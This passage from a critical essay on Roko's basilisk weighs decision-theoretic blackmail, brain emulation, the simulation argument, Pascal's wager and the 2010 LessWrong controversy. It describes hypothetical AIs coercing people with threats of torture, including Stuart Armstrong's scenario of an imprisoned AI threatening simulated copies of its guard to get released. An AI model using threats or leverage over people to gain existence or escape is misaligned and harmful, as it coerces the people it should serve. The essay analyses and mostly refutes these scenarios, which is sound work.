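Whatever the person does, the AI loses nothing by leaving her alone, and if she refused, it saves the resources it would have used to punish her. She therefore has good reason to suspect a bluff unless she can follow the AI's reasoning closely enough to rule one out. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs that knew a great deal about each other and badly wanted to cooperate might be able to rule out the equivalent trick in a prisoner's dilemma. He saw no reason for a person to make the same effort, since it would only give a blackmailer a motive to hurt her.

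He added that he knew of other obstacles but was keeping them to himself in case somebody found a way around the ones he had described. Readers can't assess the obstacles he withheld, so these add nothing to the public case against the basilisk.

### Refusing to pay

A person who did have Alice's knowledge could still refuse to give in. In an angry 2010 comment on Roko's post, Yudkowsky claimed there was an obvious stable outcome in which agents accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He admitted that nobody had proved this yet.

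An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how refusing can protect a victim. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right. A follower of CDT would pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, so she starts the program. A follower of FDT would refuse, so she never starts it.

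Schwarz reaches a different conclusion about a similar case. He agrees that a man known to refuse blackmail irrationally would be less likely to face it. But he argues that once the demand has arrived, it is too late to avoid being blackmailed, and refusing only makes things worse for the man. This is a reasonable objection to refusing actual blackmail, but a weaker one to refusing the basilisk, because nobody has received a demand from the AI or knows that it would punish anyone.

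Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) are open to a stranger trick. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. The letter explains this rule. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would prove that she has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying cannot get rid of termites.

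Suppose that half of all such houses have termites. A homeowner who always pays loses $500,500 on average ($500,000 from termites and $500 from paying when a letter comes), while one who never pays loses $500,000. Paying doesn't make termites any less likely. It only means that a letter, when it comes, is good news. Somebody who gave money to AI research to reassure herself that she wasn't among the basilisk's victims could be making the same mistake.

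People can discourage unfair demands without refusing them every time. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a game in which an experimenter offers two players $10 to divide. One player proposes a split. If the other accepts, each gets the agreed share, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who accepts anything better than nothing will take $1, so a proposer who knows this will offer only $1. But if she refuses every offer below $5, she gets nothing whenever the proposer thinks a slightly smaller share is fair.

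Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair splits some of the time. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. On average the proposer then gets just under $6 × 5/6 = $5, so he would have done at least as well by asking for half. If he demands $8, she accepts with a probability just under 5/8. He gains nothing by committing to the demand beforehand, since her response depends only on what he demands.

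How often someone facing a threat has to refuse depends on how much a refusal hurts the other side. Suppose that in a game of chicken each driver loses 100 in a crash, and that if only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would gain 2 on average. Against a driver determined to go straight, it is enough to swerve 97% of the time and refuse the other 3%, because the determined driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 he would average with the coin toss.

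Roko's AI loses much less when a person refuses. With *g* at 100, *c* at 1 and *q0* at 0, she would have to give in less than about 1% of the time to make punishing a bad policy. The less an AI loses by carrying out a threat, the more consistently people have to refuse it, and someone who doesn't know how much the AI would lose would do best to always refuse.

### Telling threats from offers, and rushing to commit

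An agent that refuses threats and accepts offers must tell them apart. A natural test is whether the other party proposes to leave you worse off than if you had never met. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver finds a stranger already dying in the desert, so she is making an offer when she asks $1,000 for a lift. If she had driven him there and abandoned him before naming her price, she would be making a threat. Roko's "living hell" is clearly a threat by this test.

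Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose an AI learned to cure old age and withheld the cure from everyone who had not helped build the AI. Those people would be no worse off than if the AI had never existed, but much worse off than if it had given everyone the cure. Whether the AI's policy is a threat or an offer depends on which of these comparisons is used.

Disagreements of this sort could be dangerous between agents that had bound themselves to punish threats. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, even when someone's past malice created the choice they face. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and will usually give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do, even if it hasn't thought carefully about what to commit to. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as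 a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and notes that this would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each bind themselves to punish bullies, but they use different mathematical rules for dividing a gain to judge whether a demand is fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which roughly makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which roughly gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When the AIs meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and their commitments lead to a war that neither wanted. He thinks such outcomes might be a serious problem but is not certain.

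An agent gains from committing first only if the other agent learns of the commitment before making its own choice. In the game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel has no effect on an opponent whose eyes are shut. People today are like that opponent, because they cannot see whether any future AI has committed itself to anything.

### Why there is no general proof

The perfect-predictor example shows that FDT resists one kind of blackmailer, but there is no accepted proof that logical decision theories resist blackmail in general. A small game illustrates the difficulty: Carol has a cookie, and Dave can threaten to blow them both up unless she hands it over. If Carol's fixed policy is to refuse, Dave does best not to threaten her. If Dave's fixed policy is to make the threat regardless and carry it out if she refuses, Carol does best to give him the cookie. Each player therefore does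 better if the other adapts.

In a sense, Carol's refusal is also a threat, because it means that Dave must keep quiet or they will both die. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* reversed Roko's threat in the same way, proposing to demand a vast reward from the AI and to build a worse one out of spite if it refused. Exact copies in identical positions could each assume that the other would make the same choice, but Carol and Dave are in different positions, and the theories do not yet determine how one's choice depends on the other's.

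One possible solution is for both sides to commit to modest demands before they learn anything about each other. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) defends this solution for artificial superintelligences (ASIs), on the grounds that they would probably be good at guessing what the other side considers fair. If each side claims 49% of what they are dividing, only 2% is wasted. Within days, however, the paper's author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might gain by making an exception to its commitment for stubborn opponents who committed themselves without knowing that it would do so, and rash commitments could then be advantageous.

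Wei Dai included commitment races in his 2023 list of problems without definitive solutions, and was not sure that UDT was on the right track. Another puzzle on his list concerns a population in which most agents follow a logical decision theory, a few follow CDT and nobody can tell which are which. Suppose that 90% follow a logical theory and random pairs play the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If the logical agents all cooperate, they average 0.9 × 10 = $9 each, while the CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 1 = $13.60. An AI that followed CDT might therefore have no reason to change, and it would never punish people for what they did before it existed.

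### The best case that the threat works on people

A defender of the basilisk can accept that people know very little about future AIs and still argue that they know enough to predict that one would carry out the threat. On this view, the AI doesn't have to be benevolent, because existing sooner and in more possible futures would help it achieve almost any goal. The defender can also say that a person needs to understand only the AI's reasoning about whether to punish, rather than its whole mind, and that this reasoning is short enough to fit in a blog post. People often make predictions from such limited knowledge. For example, a driver approaching a blind bend in France can be confident that oncoming cars will keep to the right without knowing anything about the people in them.

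A defender of Roko's argument can add that the AI could spend as few resources on punishment as it liked, perhaps by punishing only a few people chosen at random. Roko's idea has frightened some people, so a few would probably help create the AI. If punishment takes few enough resources, help from those few would be enough to make the threat worth carrying out.

The fact that Roko's argument frightens some people doesn't show that the AI would carry out the threat. They are reacting to the argument itself, so their fear raises the probability that they help by the same amount whether the AI would punish (*q1*) or not (*q0*). Punishing only a few people, chosen by lot, would take fewer resources, but even those would be wasted if punishment brings in no extra help.

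The claim about short reasoning is harder to answer, but the reasoning fits two outcomes. In one, the AI punishes because people would give in to an AI that punished, and in the other, it doesn't because people would refuse. Similarly, a driver can work out by reasoning alone that everybody will want to keep to the same side of the road, but not which side. She knows the French drive on the right because she has seen French traffic, but nobody has seen how superintelligences behave.

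Löb's theorem can be used to prove that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, but no comparable theorem shows that people will give in to the AI's threat and that the AI will punish those who don't. A person who follows Roko's argument correctly still can't conclude that the AI will punish anyone, because a superintelligence could follow the same argument and reject it for reasons she couldn't understand.

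Doubts about several steps in the basilisk argument make the scenario less probable, even if no single doubt refutes it. Defenders sometimes point out, correctly, that critics disagree about which objection is decisive, but this disagreement does little to remove the doubts.

People could also deliberately build an AI that wanted revenge on those who had opposed it. It would punish them without needing an unusual decision theory. Its makers could announce this in advance and show people the code. That would be an ordinary threat from people who already exist.

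### Whether a benevolent AI would do it

The AI Roko imagined was benevolent and pursued humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). His best argument that it would carry out the threat is the number of lives it might save by arriving earlier, which at 150,000 deaths a day is about 104 for each minute gained. A utilitarian AI might judge that saving them justified the suffering of a few people who had refused to help.

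But a benevolent AI would count its victims' suffering as a harm, so cheap computing would not by itself make *c* small. Suppose that torturing one person is ten times as bad as one person's help is good, so that *c* is 1,000 and *g* is 100. If nobody would help without the threat, punishing is worthwhile only if *q1*, the share of threatened people who give in, is greater than 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. A milder punishment would reduce *c*, but it would presumably frighten fewer people.

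CEV makes Roko's conclusion even less likely, because the intended victims would be among the people whose extrapolated wishes had to agree. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI following CEV would not torture people for having heard of Roko's idea, since torture and blackmail go against common human values. He later said that his alarm in 2010 was about possible variants of the idea, and that he had never believed Roko's version.

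Roko's AI would punish people for breaking a rule that nobody had made at the time, with a penalty that few people would accept for any crime. Most people approve of some deterrent punishments, such as fines for tax evasion, but legislators publish tax laws before the tax is due, and taxpayers can look them up. Humanity might come to approve of the AI's punishment if it knew more and thought for longer, but Roko gave no good reason to expect that.

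Benevolence also makes the threat harder to believe. People will fear the AI less if they expect it to be kind, so it can gain less from a policy of punishment. The idea that a benevolent superintelligence would carry out Roko's threat is therefore conjectural.

A hostile AI would not mind its victims' suffering, so it might have little reason not to punish them. But predicting what it would do requires knowing which of many possible goals it had, and some of those goals might lead it to punish people for helping. It remains open whether some AI could have good reason to punish a person like Alice, who had read its code and would have given in. Nobody has explained how the AI would gain anything by carrying out the threat against people who cannot read its code.

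## Whether a person from the past could be recreated and punished

If a person who refused to help is still alive when the AI comes into existence, the AI doesn't need to recreate her. It could lock her up or hurt her, as a human tyrant might. Roko's scenario would then not depend on recreating people from the past, so the difficulty of doing that shouldn't reassure a thirty-year-old who expects a superintelligence within twenty years.

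Popular versions of the basilisk usually assume that the person has died and that the AI torments a computer simulation of her. The simulation must be conscious, since otherwise nobody suffers. It must also resemble her closely, and she must have some reason to care what happens to it, perhaps because it would in some sense be her.

### Computing power

The most thorough way to copy a person would be whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation in a narrow sense, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain. An emulation has to produce them by the same internal steps.

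In 2008, the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. A crude model treats each neuron, a cell that carries the brain's signals, as a counter that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and track the electric currents through each one. A faithful emulation might even have to follow individual molecules.

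The supercomputer El Capitan performs more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is over a thousand times the lowest estimate, but less than two trillionths of the highest. Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips built by the AI company xAI in 2024, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ operations per second at lower precision. Reaching 10³⁰ from there would take a ten-billionfold increase. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, and at that rate the increase would take about 42 years. Memory and the connections between chips have improved more slowly, and they already limit large brain models more than processing speed does.

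Researchers have used 14,000 graphics chips to run a network of simplified neurons on roughly the scale of a human brain, but they had no complete map of anyone's brain to base it on. No one knows yet whether a computer could emulate a person. A superintelligence could presumably build much better computers than ours, so computing power would probably be its smallest difficulty.

### Maps of brains

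A connectome is a map of the neurons and synapses in all or part of a brain. To make one, researchers preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The newest complete map, published on 3 September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. News reports give different counts of its synapses. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives about 125 million connections, while The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million.

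The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre. MICrONS Explorer's *cortical mm3* lists 200,000 cells of all kinds and 523 million synapses in that volume. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) puts the number of neurons at around 84,000, while Zanichelli and colleagues put it at about 120,000.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly, brain (2024) | about 140,000 | over 50 million |
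| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | over 166,000 | 125 million to over 300 million |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of cortex (2025) | 84,000 to 120,000 | 523 million |
| Human, 1 mm³ of cortex (2024) | about 16,000 | 150 million |
| Human, whole brain (estimate) | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain, and when its makers released it they had fully checked only 104 of its cells.

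Wiring maps also leave a lot out. Electron microscope images contain little information about which chemical a synapse uses, which receptors respond to it or how easily a neuron fires. Researchers published the wiring of a worm with about 300 neurons in 1986, and forty years later the best simulations of the worm reproduce only some basic behaviours.

Within days of the fly map's release, a developer connected a simulation of its network to the video game *Doom*. He turned brightness and colour in the game into signals for certain visual neurons, and the activity of other neurons moved the player and fired the gun. IlSoftware.it points out that this was not a digital fly playing a game, because developers had chosen which neurons would control which actions.

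To recreate a particular person, the basilisk would need a map of that person's own brain, not a typical human brain. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting ways, such as a habit of turning left or right, so DNA from a lock of hair would not be enough to recover someone's character, let alone their memories. Burial or cremation normally leaves no brain to map. A brain chemically preserved straight after death would give the AI far more to work with, but very few people arrange for this.

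### What a dead person leaves behind

For nearly everyone else, the AI would have to work from letters, photographs, messages and other people's memories. These contain much less information than a brain. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 164 trillion synapses. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits, and another 4 bits could record which of 16 strengths a synapse has. At 40 bits per synapse, the neocortex alone comes to

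164 trillion × 40 = 6.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 820 terabytes.

A complete record of every word a woman said or wrote, at 20,000 words a day for 80 years, would contain 584 million words and take up about 3.5 gigabytes as plain text. The synaptic data is more than 200,000 times larger. Brains contain regular patterns, so an efficient description might need far fewer than 40 bits per synapse, but even at one bit per synapse, the data would be nearly 6,000 times larger than the text.

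A camera that a person wore all their life could record hundreds of terabytes of video, but most of it would show walls, faces and weather. Very little would help anyone work out how that person's neurons were connected.

When the useful records contain far less information than the brain, a vast number of different brains fit them equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate her style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

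A defender of the basilisk can reasonably reply that many differences between brains probably don't affect who someone is, and that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from small clues. But even a superintelligence couldn't work out what a woman dreamed one night in 1987 if she told nobody and the dream left no trace in any record.

### Information that nobody can gather

The defender might then appeal to physics, which in one sense does preserve the past. In Newton's mechanics, the exact positions and speeds of the balls on a snooker table determine where they were a moment ago as well as where they will go next. Quantum mechanics has a similar property for a system that nothing outside disturbs. If someone burns a diary, the ash, smoke, heat and light together still depend on what she wrote, and a being that knew their exact state could in principle calculate the text. (Some interpretations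 of quantum mechanics deny that information always survives, and physicists have argued for decades about what happens to it in black holes.)

This doesn't mean anyone could read the diary. Small errors grow quickly when particles collide. If each collision made an error ten times larger, ten collisions would make it ten billion times larger, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from measuring the exact state of an unknown particle. Some of the heat from a fire in 1950 left the Earth as infrared light, which is now more than 70 light years away, and nothing can catch up with it.

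The survival of the information in this sense is a derived result, but the claim that an AI could gather enough of it to rebuild a dead person's brain is conjectural.

### Imitating people from interviews

An AI might settle for an imitation that behaves like the dead person. The best evidence on how well this works comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person would. They removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

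| Source of the answers | Match with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Model given age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

These figures come from a revised version of the study that used the model Claude Opus 5.5. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats a widely quoted earlier result that the imitations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. That kind of ratio can mislead, because in the revised figures giving everybody the most common answer scores 75%, compared with 87% (69.4/79.5) for the model given the interview.

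Participants also played five games for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma. The interviews didn't help the imitations predict people's choices in these games. The imitations did no better than a guess that everyone would make the average choice, partly because they behaved more like perfectly rational money-makers than real people do. This is a problem for the basilisk scenario, since Roko's AI would punish people for what they did with their money.

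A later project, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), predicts how groups answer opinion surveys, without using interviews. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups about 84% of the time. Predicting such differences doesn't bring anyone closer to copying an individual.

Park and colleagues showed that a model can predict many of a living person's survey answers after a long conversation with her. But matching a person's answers is different from being that person. Two strangers could give identical answers to a survey, and nobody would think that hurting one of them punished the other.

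### Whether the copy would suffer

Even if the AI somehow overcame all this and made a perfect emulation, it could punish the emulation only if the emulation were conscious. Bostrom (2016), in *Are you in a computer simulation?*, calls the required assumption substrate independence, the idea that conscious experience depends on the pattern of computation and not on biological matter. If this is true, a computer that ran the same computations as a brain would have the same experiences.

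One argument that an emulated brain could have experiences starts with a surgeon replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The patient would behave normally throughout, and it is hard to say when her experience would stop. The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, so a simulation of a brain need not produce a mind. According to integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, experience depends on the physical structure of the machine, and an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation would have almost none. No experiment has settled whether an emulation could suffer.

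### Whether the copy would be her

Even if the copy would suffer, a selfish person has reason to fear that suffering only if it would be her own, or as bad for her as her own. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time.

On the bodily view, a person is a living human animal, or at least depends on a particular living brain. A copy made after a person's death would then be a new individual, like an identical twin born later. The original person might pity the copy, but she would have no more reason to fear its pain for her own sake than a stranger's.

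On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, a person continues as long as her memories, character and intentions do, so a perfect copy might be the same person. But many versions of this view require the copy's memories to come from her experiences in the right way. If the AI filled gaps in her records with guesses, some of the copy's memories would match hers only by luck.

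Duplicates are also a problem for the psychological view. If the AI ran two perfect copies, each would have an equal claim to be her, but they would be two people, so they couldn't both be her. Some philosophers therefore add that a copy is the original only if no other copy has an equal claim. Whether the first copy was her would then depend on whether the AI had made a second one elsewhere.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He argued that there need be no deep fact about whether the traveller has survived. In his view, what matters is how strongly the replica's memories, character and intentions are connected to the traveller's. These connections can vary in strength, and more than one replica can have them.

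Parfit's view is the least reassuring of the three if the AI can make a perfect copy, because the original person would have about as much reason to fear the copy's torture as her own. It is much more reassuring if the copy is built from letters and photographs, because that copy would have few of her real memories. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, more philosophers thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill her than thought she would survive.

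An unselfish person might care about the copy even if it were someone else, since any conscious being's suffering is bad. This matters because Roko's intended victims were altruists. But the AI could threaten an altruist just as well by promising to torture strangers, and it would not need to recreate anyone.

### Whether the reader is already in a simulation

Another version of the basilisk avoids resurrection by suggesting that the AI already exists and that the reader is one of its simulations. It borrows from the argument in *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2003), which claims a significant probability that we live in a computer simulation.

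The argument concerns civilisations at our level of development. If some of them survive to become technologically mature, they could run enormous numbers of simulations of people like their ancestors. Let *n* be the average number of these simulations per civilisation, counting civilisations that run none, and suppose that each contains as many people as one real history. The fraction of all such people who are simulated is then

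*n* / (*n* + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand ran simulations, and each of those ran a million, *n* would be 1,000 and about 99.9% of people with experiences like ours would be simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true, though he does not claim to know which: almost all civilisations like ours die out before maturity, mature civilisations have almost no interest in simulating their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

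Critics have challenged several steps of the argument. If substrate independence is false, the simulated people have no experiences and nobody could be one of them. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has disputed the assumption that a person should consider herself equally likely to be any of the people whose experiences seem the same as hers. Others object that our beliefs about computers come from the world around us, so if that world is simulated, those beliefs may be wrong about the computers outside it. Defenders answer that if our world is not simulated, those beliefs are evidence about real computers, and the argument can start from that assumption.

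A perfect simulation would contain no clue that it was one, so no observation could rule it out. The Skeptic's *Our universe is not just a computer simulation* recalls the evil demon that Descartes imagined creating a perfect illusion of an external world. No observation could rule out that illusion either. The lack of evidence against such an illusion is not evidence that it exists.

In the basilisk version, the simulator is an AI that is testing whether the reader will help to create it and will punish her if she refuses. The researcher Stuart Armstrong described a similar threat in 2010. An imprisoned AI tells its guard that it will create millions of copies of him in his present situation and torture each copy that refuses to let it out, and the guard cannot tell whether he is the original.

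This version has two advantages. The person making the decision is the person who would suffer, so the argument no longer depends on a theory of personal identity. The AI also doesn't need to recover anyone's brain, because it could invent the people it simulates.

But a simulated reader's donations cannot help create the AI, because it must already exist to run the simulation. Nor can it punish real readers in this way before it exists. The AI could gain only if real people in its past gave money because they feared they were simulated. As with the original threat, their fear would have to depend on what the AI was actually going to do, and nobody has shown how it could. Armstrong's guard is in a different position, because his AI exists and can speak to him.

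Bostrom's three-way conclusion follows from its premises, but whether we live in a simulation remains an open question. His argument does not establish who would be running the simulation or what they would want from us, so the claim that they are testing the reader's willingness to build an AI is conjecture.

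## Whether to act on the threat, and what belief in it has done

A person who doubts every step of Roko's argument might still wonder whether to give some money to AI research as a precaution. Roko put the chance that he had come to harm at only one in 500. Philosophers were debating tiny chances of enormous penalties long before anyone imagined a superintelligence.

### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness, and if not, they have given up only some worldly pleasures. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the bet seems to favour belief however unlikely God's existence is. The Conversation describes the basilisk as a variation on this wager, since in both cases people make a modest sacrifice now to satisfy a being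 that might torment them later.

Even a finite penalty can make the threat seem worth acting on. Suppose a woman thinks there is one chance in a trillion that an AI will torture her for refusing to help, and she regards the torture as equivalent to losing 10¹⁸ dollars. Her expected loss from refusing is a million dollars, so paying $1,000 to avoid it seems worthwhile. By the same calculation, avoiding the torture would take priority over her rent, her pension and nearly everything else she might spend the money on.

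An infinite penalty would make the calculation useless as a reason to donate. Roko's AI would punish anyone who gave less than all of their disposable income, so a generous donor might still be tortured. If there is any chance of that, donating and refusing both have an infinite expected loss.

### An AI that punishes helpers

The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could argue just as Pascal did, and a person cannot satisfy every jealous god at once. There are also many possible AIs, and one of them might punish the people who helped.

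Let *e1* be the probability that a future AI punishes people who did not help to build it, and *e2* the probability that one punishes people who did. Suppose that both would inflict the same penalty *L*, and that helping costs *c*. The expected losses are

refusing: *e1* × *L*

helping: *e2* × *L* + *c*

Helping is the better choice only when

(*e1* − *e2*) × *L* > *c*

With *L* at 10¹⁸ dollars and *c* at $1,000, the results are:

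| *e1* | *e2* | Loss from refusing | Loss from helping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 | help |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | refuse |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 in a trillion | $1,000,000 | $2,001,000 | refuse |

What she should do depends on a difference of one in a trillion, and nobody can estimate the behaviour of unbuilt machines that precisely. Imagining a worse torture doesn't help, because it also makes the consequences of a wrong guess worse.

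A defender of the basilisk can reply that *e1* is surely a little larger, because an AI that wants to exist has a motive to punish people who refuse to build it, while punishing its makers would seem perverse. This would be a good reply if the threat worked, but nobody has explained how an AI would gain by punishing people who cannot read its code, so the supposed motive is missing.

An AI could also have motives for punishing the people who helped build it. If it cared about humanity, it might disapprove of people who rushed to build a dangerous machine because they were afraid of it. In his 2010 comment on Roko's post, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI would probably act to cancel the effects of such blackmail, which would remove the blackmailer's reason for trying it.

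The donor also has to choose a project. Suppose that ten projects are equally likely to produce the first superintelligence, and that each AI would punish everyone who had not supported its own project. Supporting one project would reduce the number of AIs that might punish her only from ten to nine. But if each AI punished its rivals' supporters twice as harshly as people who had supported no project, she would face 9 × 2 = 18 units of expected punishment, compared with 10 for supporting none.

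Someone with no idea whether *e1* is larger than *e2* has no reason to donate out of fear, however large the penalty. She may still have other reasons to support or oppose AI research.

### Pascal's mugging and the dispute over tiny probabilities

In 2007 Yudkowsky named a related puzzle "Pascal's mugging". In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to bring him an enormous reward the next day. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, the mugger can promise something worth ten quadrillion wallets, which gives the offer an expected value of ten wallets. If Pascal is more doubtful, the mugger can promise a larger reward instead of providing evidence.

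The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a threat should be considered less probable the more people it involves. If a mugger threatens to torture *N* people unless you pay, the threat can be real only if you control the fate of *N* others. Very few people could be in that position, so the chance that you are one of them should be at most roughly 1 in *N*. This is a promising answer to threats against huge numbers of people, but it is less effective against the basilisk, which threatens one person with a very long punishment.

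Another response is that there is a limit to how bad anything can be, which economists call bounded utility. If no fate is more than a million times as bad as losing $1,000, a threat with a probability below one in a million can never justify paying $1,000. But a limit also leads to strange choices. Suppose the badness of *x* years of torture, as a fraction of the worst possible, is *x* / (*x* + 100). Ten thousand years then scores 0.9901 and a million years scores 0.9999. A 99% chance of a million years scores 0.99 × 0.9999 = 0.9899, which is slightly less bad than ten thousand years for certain, so a prisoner who reasoned this way would accept a sentence a hundred times longer in exchange for a 1% chance of going free.

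People could also treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than about one in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But many small risks can add up to a large one. Someone who ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore ten thousand separate risks of one in ten million, which together give her about a one in a thousand chance of harm.

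Some philosophers think we should act on even tiny probabilities when the stakes are high enough, a view they call fanaticism. One argument for it, which I adapt from a pattern that Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas made well known, starts with a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of life.

Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99% of the time. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by another 1%. Each swap looks good, but after 1,000 of them the man has a ticket for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years with about one chance in 23,000 of working, so he will almost certainly die that night.

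Hayden Wilkinson, who defended fanaticism in 2022, would accept the last ticket. Anyone who thinks it is worse than the first must accept one of two uncomfortable conclusions. Either there is a swap where a slight drop in probability outweighs a gain of any number of years, or a series of improvements may not add up to an improvement.

Wilkinson also argued that people who reject fanaticism sometimes refuse a gamble even though they know they would want it whatever they learned next. Jeffrey Sanford Russell objected in 2023 that fanatics break the same rule. Suppose a game pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. Its expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, so a fanatic about money values a ticket above any prize it could pay. Whatever she wins, she will wish she could swap it for a new ticket. A defender can restrict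 the rule to games with a limited number of prizes, but then has to explain why it fails for the others.

Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but a person can decide about the basilisk without resolving it, because even a committed fanatic would need a reason to think that *e1* is larger than *e2*.

### The deletion and its aftermath

Roko's post affected people within a day, though not in the way he described. He reported that one person at Yudkowsky's institute, whom he did not name, had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky replied angrily, writing "Listen to me very closely, you idiot". He wrote that only thinking about a distant blackmailer in enough detail could give it a motive to carry out its threat. He said he was banning the post to keep it from giving people nightmares or supplying that motive, although he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger.

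He then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years. According to *Roko's basilisk*, people commonly called the post "the Forbidden Post" in the following months.

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong's users believed the argument. The ban kept users from explaining their views on the site, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject for several years. Its editors also misread the argument as an appeal for donations, and other websites repeated the mistake. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, none of them cited an example of anyone using the argument to raise money.

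David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", published in *Slate* in July 2014, described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by the basilisk. The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it the same year. Yudkowsky then explained on Reddit that he had been shocked that someone who believed an idea would get its readers tortured had immediately published it. He was worried about unknown variants, not Roko's version, and thought nobody would benefit from reading about either. He admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish and called removing the post "a huge mistake".

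The ban was a poor choice however dangerous Yudkowsky thought the argument was. If he thought someone might repair it, he should not have drawn attention to it by rebuking Roko in public. If he thought nobody could, there was little to protect readers from except distress, and discussing the argument's faults openly might have relieved more of that than silence did.

### How many people believed it

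LessWrong users did not generally accept Roko's argument. Other commenters promptly rejected it in 2010. The best later evidence is a 2016 online survey of LessWrong's current and former readers about whether the argument was correct. Of the 1,469 people who answered, 72% said no, 23% said it was correct but its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5% (75 people) said yes without qualification.

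Even 5% may be too high, because eight of those 75 had said earlier in the survey that they did not know what the thought experiment was, and a few people in any survey give absurd answers for fun. But believers might also have lied or skipped the question out of embarrassment. The survey relied on volunteers and took place six years after Roko's post, so it cannot show exactly what readers thought in 2010.

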